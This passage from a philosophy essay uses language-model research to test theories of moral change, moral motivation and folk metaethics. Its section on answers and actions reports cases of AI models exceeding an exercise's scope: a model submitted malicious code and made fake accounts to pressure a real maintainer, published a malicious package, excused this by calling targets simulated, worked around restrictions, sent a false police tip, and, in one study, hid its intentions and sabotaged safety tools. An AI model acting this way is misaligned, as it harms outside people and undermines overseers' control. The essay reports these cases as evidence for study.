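If the model stops grouping the act with wrong acts once the dissenters' writings are removed from its training data, it had learned that grouping from them. The model would then add no evidence beyond their testimony, even if, as a realist may think, they had seen a moral truth. If the model still groups the act with wrong acts, the grouping must have some other basis, such as descriptions of frightened wives or the widely accepted principle that nobody may use force on an innocent person.

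### Comparison with a straight line

A model might also predict a moral change by continuing a trend already visible in its training text. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to measure changing moral attitudes, including attitudes to slavery, from which words appear near each other in dated text. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment* (Leach et al., 2023) uses a similar approach to trace how that concern grew. A model that had learned such a trend could predict its next step without any ability to judge whether that step was right.

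Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, compares modern models' forecasts of American attitudes with several simple methods, such as repeating the last figure or drawing a straight line. In one series, the percentage of Americans who said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all was 11 in 1973, 13 in 1990, 42 in 2010 and 57 in 2018. A line through the last two figures, when the change was already under way, gives 62.6 for 2021, very close to the survey result of 62. A line through the first two, from before the change began, gives about 17.

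Researchers should therefore credit a model trained on old text only for changes that extrapolation misses. There are no polls from 1930 to extrapolate from, but researchers could apply a method like that of Xie and colleagues to the model's training text. They would also have to separate the model's forecasts from its moral judgments. A model could predict that people will come to condemn spanking, as a historian might, without representing spanking as wrong.

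### What each account leads us to expect

The test could have three main results. The model might share its period's verdict, condemn the act only when the text includes dissenters, or condemn it without dissenters in cases where extrapolation fails. Each account gives us reason to expect each result under some conditions.

| Account | Shares its period's verdict | Condemns the act only with dissenters in the text | Condemns it without dissenters or a trend |
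|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | If writers ignored the harm | If only dissenters described the harm | If ordinary writing recorded the harm |
| Non-naturalist realism | If nobody had yet seen the truth | If a few people had seen it | If people had half seen it and their writing shows this |
| Response-dependence (actual responses) | If most people's responses were uniform | If a minority responded differently | If people's responses were already less settled than their verdicts |
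| Response-dependence (idealised responses) | If the text lacks the facts that later changed minds | If dissenters were better informed or more impartial | If the text contains enough to work out what informed people would think |
| Constructivism | If the model learned verdicts without the reasoning | If only dissenters followed the reasoning through | If accepted principles already implied the later verdict |
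| Expressivism | If attitudes were uniform | If attitudes were divided | If people's attitudes were already in conflict |
| Error theory | If beliefs were uniform | If beliefs were divided | If the pressures that later changed beliefs were already at work |

The third result would be the most striking, and the least welcome to someone who thinks that each period's prevailing responses settle what is wrong in that period. On that view, the model of 1930 would be mistaken about 1930. A defender could say that *our* responses settle what was wrong then, but would have to explain why ours have this authority. An essay in The Philosopher raises a related puzzle for the opposite view, realism, about whether it was already true at the big bang that slavery was always wrong. A realist can answer that it was, much as it was already true that seven is prime, but no model could help confirm this.

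The other accounts in the table would be easy to reconcile with the third result and could also be reconciled with the first. A realist can say that the people of 1930 missed the truth and the model learned from them, or that a model with 13 billion weights, trained on badly transcribed text, was too weak to infer what the text implied.

Sceptics about progress can also answer the third result by saying that the model and the later generations may have drifted in the same direction. The people who changed the law on marriage grew up with the books used to train the model, and some of those books helped to change their minds. A persuasive but mistaken argument in the books could have led both to the same error. Schwitzgebel allows for something like this even on the Random Walk Theory, since trends within one culture may have momentum for decades or centuries. Later opinion may also change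 again. If people in 2100 return to the views of 1930 on some subject, a model whose answers matched ours will have predicted only a temporary fashion.

Researchers could reduce this worry by comparing traditions that had little contact. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with its own cut-off, so a comparison with English texts from before 1840 is at least possible. If both models leaned towards the same later verdicts after researchers removed dissenters' texts and accounted for trends, momentum within a single culture could not explain the agreement, and random walks in separate cultures should not repeatedly reach the same verdicts. But shared human nature could explain it, so an idealised-response theorist might expect this agreement just as much as a realist would.

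## Evidence from the link between moral representation and behaviour

Most of the evidence so far concerns which acts a model classes as wrong. People also expect moral judgments to affect what someone does. If a friend tells you that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without reluctance, you may wonder whether she meant it. One of the main arguments for expressivism starts from this expectation. Researchers can examine it in a new way with language models, by changing the training that connects a model's moral representations with its choices and then checking whether the representations have changed too.

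### From motivation to expressivism

*Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who makes a moral judgment necessarily has some motivation to act on it. The motivation can be weak, so your friend might still be sincere if she hesitated over the steak and then gave in. *Externalists* think the motivation depends on something else, such as a desire to be good or a fear of blame, which most people have but some may lack.

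The argument for expressivism combines internalism with a theory of motivation that philosophers associate with David Hume. On this theory, a belief never moves anyone without a separate desire. Believing that spinach contains iron will lead you to eat spinach only if you want iron, and someone else could have the same belief without that desire. The argument is:

1. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong necessarily has some motivation not to do it.
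2. No belief necessarily brings motivation with it.
3. So the judgment that an act is wrong is not simply a belief.

If the judgment is an attitude such as disapproval, as expressivists think, motivation is already part of it.

Realists think that moral judgments are beliefs about independent facts, so they have to reject one of the premises. Externalist realists such as David Brink and Peter Railton reject the first. Others replace it with *conditional internalism*, the view that moral judgments motivate rational people, but that depression or exhaustion can break the connection. A moral judgment could then be a belief that a rational person acts on. John McDowell rejected the second premise. He argued that someone who sees a child's distress the way a kind person does needs no further desire to be moved by it.

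Error theorists can use the first premise too. J. L. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate anyone who recognised them. He believed that nothing else in the world motivates people in this way, and this was one of his reasons for doubting that such values exist.

### The amoralist and the change of vote

In the 1980s, Brink defended externalism with the example of an *amoralist*, someone who accepts that mocking a crying child is wrong but doesn't care. Internalists often reply, following R. M. Hare, that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas and means only that other people call the mocking wrong. But it is hard to see whose opinion an amoralist would be reporting if she disagreed with nearly everyone. She might, for example, argue with good reasons that keeping hens in tiny cages is wrong, and still not mind buying the eggs.

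Michael Smith compares the amoralist with a woman, blind from birth, who has a machine that lets her feel the colours of objects through her skin. She applies colour words correctly, but philosophers disagree about whether she makes the same colour judgments as sighted people. Smith argues that correct use of moral words likewise can't settle whether the amoralist makes moral judgments. A language model that has only read about cruelty may also use moral words correctly without making moral judgments.

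In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith also argues for conditional internalism. Suppose you have decided on moral grounds to vote for one party. The night before the election, a friend convinces you that the other party's policies are the just ones. If you are a good and strong-willed person, you will now want to vote for the other party. Smith asks why motivation follows judgment so reliably in good and strong-willed people.

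An internalist can say that the new judgment itself brings the new motivation. An externalist seems to need to posit a standing desire to do whatever is right, which combines with the new belief to produce the new motivation. Smith objects that this misdescribes good people, who care directly about the people an unjust tax would hurt. He calls it a moral fetish to care about them only because doing so is right.

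Externalists can answer that good people have both kinds of concern. Someone who has stopped loving a sick spouse may go on looking after them because it is right, and few of us would call that a fetish. The general desire to do what is right may motivate people mainly in cases like this, or when they have just changed their minds and don't yet care about the new cause for its own sake.

### Patients and psychopaths

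Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some people with brain damage are real counterexamples to internalism. Damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, an area behind the lower forehead, can leave intelligence and memory largely intact but ruin a person's ability to manage their life. The best-known patient, EVR, had a successful career until surgeons removed a tumour from this area when he was 35. Afterwards he went bankrupt and his marriage broke down, yet he did well on tests of moral reasoning.

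Most people sweat slightly when they see a disturbing picture, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. Patients like EVR also lack this response, though they can describe what is disturbing about the picture. Roskies took this as evidence that they make moral judgments without being moved by them. They learned moral words before the injury and still use them correctly, so it would be odd to say they have lost the concept of wrongness.

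Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that skin conductance measures arousal, not motivation. They also distinguished answering a question about an imaginary person's dilemma from judging what you yourself should do now. One patient listed many sensible ways to handle a social problem, then said he still wouldn't know what to do. He may have lacked the practical judgment as well as the motivation. The patients also reach some abnormal verdicts. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six of them were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several.

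Psychopaths seem closer to Brink's amoralist, since many of them hurt people without remorse. But psychologists disagree about how well psychopaths understand morality. In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of British secure hospitals and found that the psychopaths distinguished less sharply between moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. This would support internalism, because it would mean that people who don't care about wrongness don't grasp it.

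However, Blair's psychopaths may have been trying to impress him, since they tended to treat both kinds of act as seriously wrong. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl later tested 109 prisoners in a way that gave them less reason to condemn everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he told the two kinds of act apart. An internalist can still say that sorting acts as society does requires only the inverted-commas sense of "wrong".

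The internalist's reply is hard to test in people. Nobody recorded the brain state behind EVR's moral convictions before his operation, so we can't check whether the same state produced his answers afterwards.

### When a model's answers and actions differ

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it.

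In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case with simulated tools. They stopped the model just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue from the edited summary or asked it questions. When questioned with about four signs added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When allowed to continue with all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

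Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued with an attack that they described, when asked, as harmful to real people. This gap between their answers and their behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed clear evidence of a gap and the other four did not.

These models resemble the amoralist, but the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary. A model may have judged the attack harmful only because it was asked. The models' written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. A driver who would agree that texting at the wheel endangers others may not think of it when the phone buzzes. An internalist can accept this, because someone who would make a judgment if asked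 may not be making it now.

Mythos 5 also made excuses, often inferring that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. If nobody real would suffer, attacking would not be wrong in the same way, so the excuse removes the conflict between the model's verdict and its action. Since an amoralist would not need an excuse, this is evidence that the verdict had some influence on the model. The evidence is weak because a model could also learn to write excuses from the many people who make them.

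Anthropic's investigation of an earlier incident supports a similar reading. In September 2026, Anthropic described a run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. At one point, the model reasoned that uploading it to the real package index was not okay, then concluded that the index was probably simulated. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to the plan, with stronger evidence that the network was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent.

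Clearer information did change its behaviour. When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if three turns came in between. An internalist could take this as evidence of a motive that was outweighed by the momentum of the task. But the reminder was an instruction, and obeying an instruction doesn't require any view about right and wrong.

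Anthropic also examined the model's activations, partly with a tool called a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the descriptions can include things that are not in the activation. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated during 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real.

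Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. They also concern whether the model believed its setting was real and whether it was rationalising, not whether it represented the attack as wrong. The model may have had no such representation while it worked, or a strong one that did not determine what it did.

Actions alone reveal even less. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts cases from the company's tests and internal use by what Claude did, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic attributes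 most of the cases to "persistence", its term for working around a restriction instead of stopping. Researchers would need to look for a moral representation in the model's activations at the time to tell whether it made a moral judgment but persisted anyway, or never made one.

### Steering values and retraining conduct

Steering offers a more direct test of whether a representation affects choices. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes on abstract discussions of each value. The probes also responded to stories that illustrated a value without naming it. The story for curiosity, for example, was about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found.

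The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering made the models more likely to judge that a story concerned the value and to choose the option that expressed it. But when the models judged whether abstract passages concerned the value, the average probability of "relevant" stayed near 50 per cent however strongly the researchers steered.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors that steering does not move. They also mention that the abstract passages may be in a range where steering has little visible effect, which the design makes quite likely. Suppose that steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the answer's probability. An answer at 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent, but one at 99 per cent rises only to 99.6, and one at 1 per cent only to 2.7. If half of the passages start at 99 per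 cent and half at 1 per cent, the average moves from 50 to about 51. The models' judgments of the abstract passages did cluster near the extremes, whereas the researchers had removed extreme cases from the other two tests. The same change in log-odds could therefore have shifted the results of those tests but barely moved the average for the abstract passages.

One direction affected both how a model interpreted events and what it chose, which is the more useful finding for the debate about motivation. Both expressivists and realists like McDowell would welcome a state that plays both roles. But recognising that a story is about rest is different from judging that rest is good, and choosing a nap doesn't require a moral judgment. The experiment shows that value representations can guide choices, but it doesn't show that any of them is a moral judgment.

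In another experiment, recognising harm and acting on it seem to depend on separate states. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presents preliminary research on a Claude model answering two-option factual questions. When the user said they planned to use the answer to cause harm, the model often picked the wrong option. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored most of the lost accuracy. An externalist would expect roughly this arrangement, in which one state detects harm and another makes the model act on it. The match would be closer if the first state represented the user's plan as wrong and not just as harmful.

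Further training can also change a model's conduct far beyond the behaviour that the training rewards. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code to teach a security class. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a later experiment at Anthropic, in which a model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

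Some of the misaligned answers from Betley's model were themselves moral views, such as that AI systems should enslave people. This counts against seeing the model as an amoralist that kept its moral views and lost its motivation. Its verdicts and its conduct got worse together, as an internalist would expect. An externalist can reply that the training taught the model to play a nastier character, with both nastier opinions and nastier desires. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse such changes. The quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost its earlier grasp of right and wrong, but researchers would have to follow a moral direction through both rounds of training to confirm this.

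### Judgment without motivation, or representation without judgment

The obvious first step is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Yu and colleagues found that post-training changed how strongly moral directions affected a model's questionnaire answers. It might likewise change how strongly a moral representation influences the model's choices, even if the representation itself survives.

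An externalist could say that both versions make the same moral judgments and that post-training changed only how much the model cares about them. An internalist could say that if the representation doesn't influence the model's choices, the model represents acts as wrong without judging them to be wrong, just as an anthropologist can know what a village condemns without condemning it.

Base models complicate the comparison because they don't behave consistently. If a base model continues a bully's diary and its moral representation doesn't make the bully any kinder, the model is predicting text well rather than lacking motivation. It would be better to compare two assistants built from the same base model, since each would behave fairly consistently.

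Researchers would also need a way to measure motivation. Lu appeals to Michael Bratman's account of intentions as states that organise action and guide deliberation, which doesn't require conscious feeling. Researchers could similarly test whether a moral representation affects what an assistant chooses. A high refusal rate would not be enough to show this, because an assistant might refuse certain requests based on their wording.

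Suppose the researchers train one assistant with rewards for considerate conduct and the other with rewards for points in a game. They also train both on moral questions so that neither loses the ability to classify acts. Each assistant then chooses between two messages to a crying child, one mocking and one comforting. The researchers vary whether the direction for "wrong" is intact or suppressed, and whether the mocking message earns extra points. Together with the two kinds of training, this gives eight combinations. The percentages in the table are invented.

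| Rewarded for | Direction for "wrong" | Calls the mocking wrong | Comforts when points are equal | Comforts when mocking earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate conduct | Intact | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Considerate conduct | Suppressed | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| Points | Intact | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Points | Suppressed | 60% | 50% | 5% |

Suppressing the direction causes the same 35-percentage-point drop in both assistants' verdicts. It also reduces how often the considerate assistant comforts the child, by 30 percentage points when the rewards are equal and 35 when they are not. It does not change what the points-driven assistant does.

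The condition with equal points matters because internalism requires only *some* motivation. If the points-driven assistant had comforted the child 70 per cent of the time when both options earned equal points, and 50 per cent once its direction was suppressed, its verdict would have had a weak influence that extra points could outweigh. If it comforts the child exactly half of the time in both cases, there is no sign of influence.

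Before trusting such a result, researchers would need to make two checks in addition to the usual controls for steering. They would need to confirm that the direction responds to the same acts in both assistants. They would also need to check whether each assistant treated the child as real, since Mythos 5 shows how easily a model can disregard a harm by calling its victim simulated.

Externalists would say that the points-driven assistant is the amoralist they have always described, and a better case than EVR's because we can see that the same pattern produces the same verdicts in an assistant that acts on them. An unconditional internalist would answer that a pattern is a moral judgment partly because it motivates action. In the points-driven assistant it no longer does, so the assistant is only classifying acts. Knowing every detail of the pattern doesn't settle this, because the two sides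 disagree about which of its effects make it a judgment.

Conditional internalists could accept that the points-driven assistant judges the mocking to be wrong and call it practically irrational, but they would then have to explain why it is irrational. A depressed person who can't act on their moral judgments usually has trouble acting on their other goals too, but this assistant may pursue points with perfect efficiency. If it is irrational only in that it ignores its moral judgments, conditional internalism comes close to the empty claim that moral judgments motivate everyone except those they don't motivate. Smith would reply that rationality requires more than efficiency, but that is part of what he and the externalists disagree about.

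The researchers could also adapt Smith's election example to the considerate assistant. They would persuade it that something it used to accept, such as keeping hens in tiny cages, is wrong, and then see whether it stopped buying the eggs for its user. If it did, they could suppress components of the model to find the mechanism. Suppressing a single component might break the link between judgment and choice for hens, children and promises alike, in which case the assistant would have something like the externalist's standing desire to do what is right. Anthropic's refusal feature is a small hint that models may work this way. Smith could still keep his view by describing that component as the assistant's capacity to be rational. If the links broke only one at a time, each judgment would seem to bring its own motivation.

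### From motivation to realism

Internalism is a claim about every possible moral judgment, so one clear counterexample would refute it. But the points-driven assistant is a counterexample only if it makes moral judgments, and an unconditional internalist denies that it does because its apparent moral judgments don't motivate it. If the assistant met Lu's conditions for having an ethics of its own, that denial would be less plausible, and we would have better reason to think that a moral judgment can fail to motivate whoever makes it.

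Expressivism could still be true despite that discovery. Some expressivists need only the weaker claim that moral judgments *normally* motivate, or that a community must generally act on its moral judgments for them to count as moral. Either claim allows for the occasional amoralist. Even if the argument from motivation failed, realism would not be the only alternative to expressivism. An error theorist can think that moral judgments are false beliefs that don't motivate, and a response-dependence theorist can think that they are true beliefs about human reactions, which someone could hold without sharing those reactions.

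If the experiments instead made internalism more plausible, realists could still use conditional internalism or McDowell's reply to Hume. Suppose someone gives realism a probability of 0.5 if externalism is true and 0.4 if internalism is true, and initially considers the two equally likely. Their overall probability for realism is 0.45. If an experiment raised their probability for externalism from 0.5 to 0.8, their probability for realism would rise only to 0.48. The experiment would matter much more only if they thought realism fit very badly with internalism, which is what Smith and McDowell set out to disprove.

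## Evidence from what people and models say about the status of morality

Internalists and externalists disagree partly about what people mean when they call an act wrong. Philosophers have usually tried to answer such questions by reflecting on how they themselves talk, and many have concluded that ordinary people talk like realists. Brink and others argue that if morality seems objective to ordinary people, we have some reason to believe that it is, and anti-realists need a stronger reason to the contrary. Philosophers call this the presumptive argument. According to the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), they used to offer no real evidence that morality does seem objective to ordinary people. Psychologists have since run dozens of studies on what people think about the status of morality. Language models learned from people's writing,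 so researchers can also ask what conception of morality the models picked up.

### Bank robbery, abortion and Frank Sinatra

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes. The students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6 and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. In a second experiment, 76 people, nearly all of them Princeton undergraduates, instead said whether there could be a correct answer about whether each statement was true.

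| Statement | Average agreement (first experiment) | Called it true | Said there could be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 5.8 | 98% | 97% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.8 | 61% | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.9 | 54% | 79% |
| Giving much of one's income to charity anonymously is good | 5.4 | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 4.4 | 8% | 17% |
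| Abortion is permissible | 4.1 | 2% | 22% |
| Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 4.9 | 3% | 17% |

The students agreed with the statement about racial discrimination at least as strongly as with the one about Boston, but only about half of them called the discrimination statement true. They answered on abortion much as they did on Sinatra. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment put all eight moral statements in the same category.

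The researchers then told each student that an earlier participant had disagreed with them about certain statements, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. They combined this answer with the earlier one into a score from 1 (least objective) to 3. Facts averaged 2.91, moral statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. In the second experiment, moral statements scored about as high as facts. But this part of the study used only statements the student felt strongly about, which probably left out many of the students' answers on abortion and assisted death.

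Jennifer Wright and colleagues later repeated the study but let participants decide which statements were moral. Pölzler and Wright's 2019 review, *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, reports that objectivity ratings for the statements most participants classed as moral still ranged from 5 to 85 per cent. Wright and colleagues called this pattern *metaethical pluralism*, meaning that people treat some moral claims as objective but not others.

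*Moral objectivism in cross cultural perspective*, by Beebe, Qiaoan, Wysocki and Endara (2015), reports patterns among Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants very similar to those among American students. How objective participants considered a claim depended partly on how strongly they held their own opinion and how much they thought their society agreed. In *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), Beebe and Sackris found that younger participants considered moral statements less objective than older ones did.

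People's answers also depend on who is disagreeing. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) reports six studies in which people gave apparently objectivist answers when two members of their own culture disagreed. Their answers became more relativist as the cultures became more different, and some of the studies included aliens obsessed with pentagons. *Folk moral objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and Piazza, 2021) defends a more limited form of objectivism, in which people think only one side can be right about harmful acts they perceive as unjust.

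### More answers to choose from

Sarkissian and colleagues' result exposes a flaw in Goodwin and Darley's earlier scoring method, which would count a cultural relativist as an objectivist. Someone who thinks each culture settles its own morality will also say that when two Americans disagree about bank robbery, one of them is mistaken, because America presumably has only one prevailing view of it.

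Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to correct this. They first taught participants the difference between moral and metaethical claims and tested whether they had understood it. They recruited 172 people online and at an American college, and kept the answers of the 117 who had paid attention and understood enough. These participants chose among descriptions of realism, divine command, cultural relativism, individual subjectivism, error theory and non-cognitivism. They also picked a metaphor for moral facts, such as "discovered" or "cultural inventions", and compared morality with science, taste and other subjects. Finally, they interpreted disagreements. Those who said that only one side of a disagreement was right then considered the same disagreement between members of different cultures.

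On questions about morality in general, 77 per cent of the answers were anti-realist. On ten particular claims, such as that Martin Luther King was a righteous man, the figure was 89 per cent. Nobody gave consistently realist answers. When Pölzler and Wright ignored the follow-up question and scored the answers about particular claims in the older way, the realist share rose from 11 to 40 per cent.

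The study's own options may have pushed the results in the other direction. Four of the six theories were anti-realist, so people choosing at random would have picked an anti-realist theory 67 per cent of the time, and the participants did so 68 per cent of the time. They weren't choosing at random, since 30 per cent chose non-cognitivism and only 4 per cent error theory, but a list with more realist theories might have attracted more realists. The ten claims also didn't include anything as extreme as murder. None of the options was an idealised-response view, so we learn little about the rival that has been hardest to separate from realism.

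In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022) asked 409 people, almost all Americans, whether progress, knowledge and error were possible in an objective sense, only relative to a culture or person, or not at all. For particular moral claims, 28 per cent of answers allowed for objective error, which is closer to the 23 per cent for preferences than to the 46 per cent for science.

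The science figure is odd, though, because more than half of the answers rejected the option that someone could be objectively wrong about whether the earth is flat, whether Boston is further north than Miami or whether water is H2O. Some participants may have meant that nobody could get such easy questions wrong. If so, low scores for moral claims may not show that people consider them subjective either.

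### Certainty, consensus and the word "objective"

Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants don't interpret such questions as researchers intend. Goodwin and Darley had asked people to explain why the other person disagreed with them, and excluded only seven of 102 responses as misreadings. Bush and Moss recoded 100 of the explanations. About 41 per cent clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral views. Another 44 per cent gave a different reason, often that the other person was imagining special circumstances, such as an emergency that would justify robbing a bank.

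Uncertainty also makes survey answers about disagreement hard to interpret. In research by James Beebe that Bush and Moss discuss, 45 per cent of Americans said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct, as did 48 to 53 per cent of people in China, Poland and Ecuador. They probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows. It is hard to believe that half of them think historical facts vary from person to person. Someone who says that both sides could be correct about abortion may likewise be unsure of the answer without doubting that there is one.

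This could also explain why people call a moral claim more objective when they think most others accept it. Agreement makes people more confident, and confident people are more likely to say that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. Ayars and Nichols propose another explanation, that people reasonably treat agreement as evidence that there is a single fact to agree about. Experiments confirm that telling people about a consensus makes their answers more objectivist, but both explanations predict this.

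Asking people directly whether there is an "objective" moral truth has the same problem. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults what it means to say that moral truth is objective. One of the two coders found three answers that clearly described moral truth as independent of anyone's opinion, and the other found none. About 40 per cent described something closer to relativism, for example that everyone has a different view of what is moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many studies also seem to measure belief in a single morality for everyone, which is different from believing that morality is independent of opinion.

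*Schrödinger's Categories* (Bush, 2023) defends a more radical conclusion, that folk metaethics is indeterminate. On this view, most people are neither realists nor anti-realists about morality until a researcher makes them choose. Similarly, a shopkeeper can count change for forty years without any view on whether numbers exist outside space and time. If a survey offers her three theories of number, she will pick one that she didn't hold before the survey.

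Pölzler and Wright reply that their participants passed comprehension checks, gave explanations that roughly fitted their answers, and were more consistent than chance would predict. Bush and Moss object that training people in philosophy may reveal only what they think after training. Some of Pölzler and Wright's figures support Bush. When choosing among theories of morality in general, 7 per cent of participants chose individual subjectivism, but 47 per cent of the same participants gave the answer it implies when they interpreted a disagreement about an unspecified act. Many apparently had no settled view that could produce the same answer to both questions, though some may have found one of the questions confusing.

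### What philosophers and models answer

Philosophers understand the question but disagree about the answer. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Another of the PhilPapers *Survey questions* offered five more specific options. About 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, 27 per cent non-naturalism, 21 per cent constructivism, 11 per cent expressivism and 5 per cent error theory.

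We can't tell from these percentages how many philosophers accept realism in the strong sense, because the survey didn't define "realism" and some constructivists call themselves realists. The figures are also hard to compare with those for the public. When Pölzler and colleagues asked philosophers and philosophy students their questions about progress, knowledge and error, they didn't mostly give the objectivist answers either.

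Researchers could give the same five options to a language model, but those studying models' moral views have mostly asked which acts are wrong rather than what wrongness is. The moral tests that *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews mostly concern moral foundations, stages of moral reasoning, and the choice between rules and consequences. Models' answers are unstable even on these more familiar subjects. In work the review describes, Simmons found that models adjusted their moral justifications to match whatever political identity the prompt mentioned. In other studies, models' scores on a test of moral reasoning fell substantially when the language or the prompt changed. A question about the nature of wrongness is more abstract, so its wording could affect the answers even more.

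Post-training can influence a model's metaethics more directly. In its published constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to treat moral questions with the rigour and humility they would bring to open empirical ones. A Claude model that compares ethics with science may therefore be following its developer's guidance. Another company might train its assistant to say that thoughtful people disagree about the status of morality. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models may describe themselves in socially desirable ways, and modesty about the foundations of ethics is socially desirable in an assistant.

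The PhilPapers results are probably also in models' training data, since people discuss them widely online. If a model chose realism in 62 per cent of runs, it might only be reproducing the survey. A useful study would put the five options in every order, compare base and post-trained versions of several models, ask in several languages, and check whether a model that chooses expressivism also interprets particular disagreements as an expressivist would. If a model's answers vary as much as those of Pölzler and Wright's participants, it would be a mistake to credit it with any metaethical view.

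### Mixed talk and a prediction about models

If metaethical pluralism is roughly right, moral talk may be a mixture, and people may not be confused about a single subject called morality. In *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics* (2009), Michael Gill questions the assumption, common in twentieth-century metaethics, that ordinary moral discourse is uniform and determinate enough to prove one side right. Some parts of it may fit realism, others expressivism, and some neither. For example, people might describe an objective feature when they condemn a bank robbery but express a preference when they complain about smoking in public places.

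In 2008, Don Loeb drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same material. Gill allows different parts of moral talk to work differently, but Loeb suspects that moral words themselves contain incompatible commitments. If being wrong requires an act to be wrong whatever anyone thinks, and also requires its wrongness to depend on what people think, then no act can be wrong, because the two requirements contradict each other. Loeb would then reach the error theorist's conclusion by studying language, without searching the world for moral facts.

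On either proposal, we should expect a model to learn the mixture. When people argue online, somebody might post a map if the question is whether Boston is north of Miami, or write "each to their own" if it is whether coriander tastes good. Hardly anyone writes "each to their own" about bank robbery, but some people do about eating meat. A model has to represent these differences to predict replies accurately.

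All the accounts of morality lead us to expect this mixture. A realist can say that people recognise the objective wrongness of robbery and are less sure about meat. An expressivist can say that people tolerate some differences in attitude and not others. An error theorist can say that some false beliefs are more popular than others. So finding the same mixture in a model would not favour any of these accounts over the others.

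We could still learn more from a model than from surveys about how people conceive of morality. Brink says that his appeal to common sense is "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll", because he cares about what moral thought and practice presuppose. Surveys can study these presuppositions only by asking questions that people may misunderstand. A base model is trained on arguments that people had for their own reasons, without a researcher or a list of options.

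### Comparing three kinds of disagreement

Researchers could study this inside a model by writing short exchanges in which two people disagree about a fact, a taste or a moral claim. They would compute a direction in the model's activations that separates the factual disagreements from those about taste, then see where the moral disagreements fall along it.

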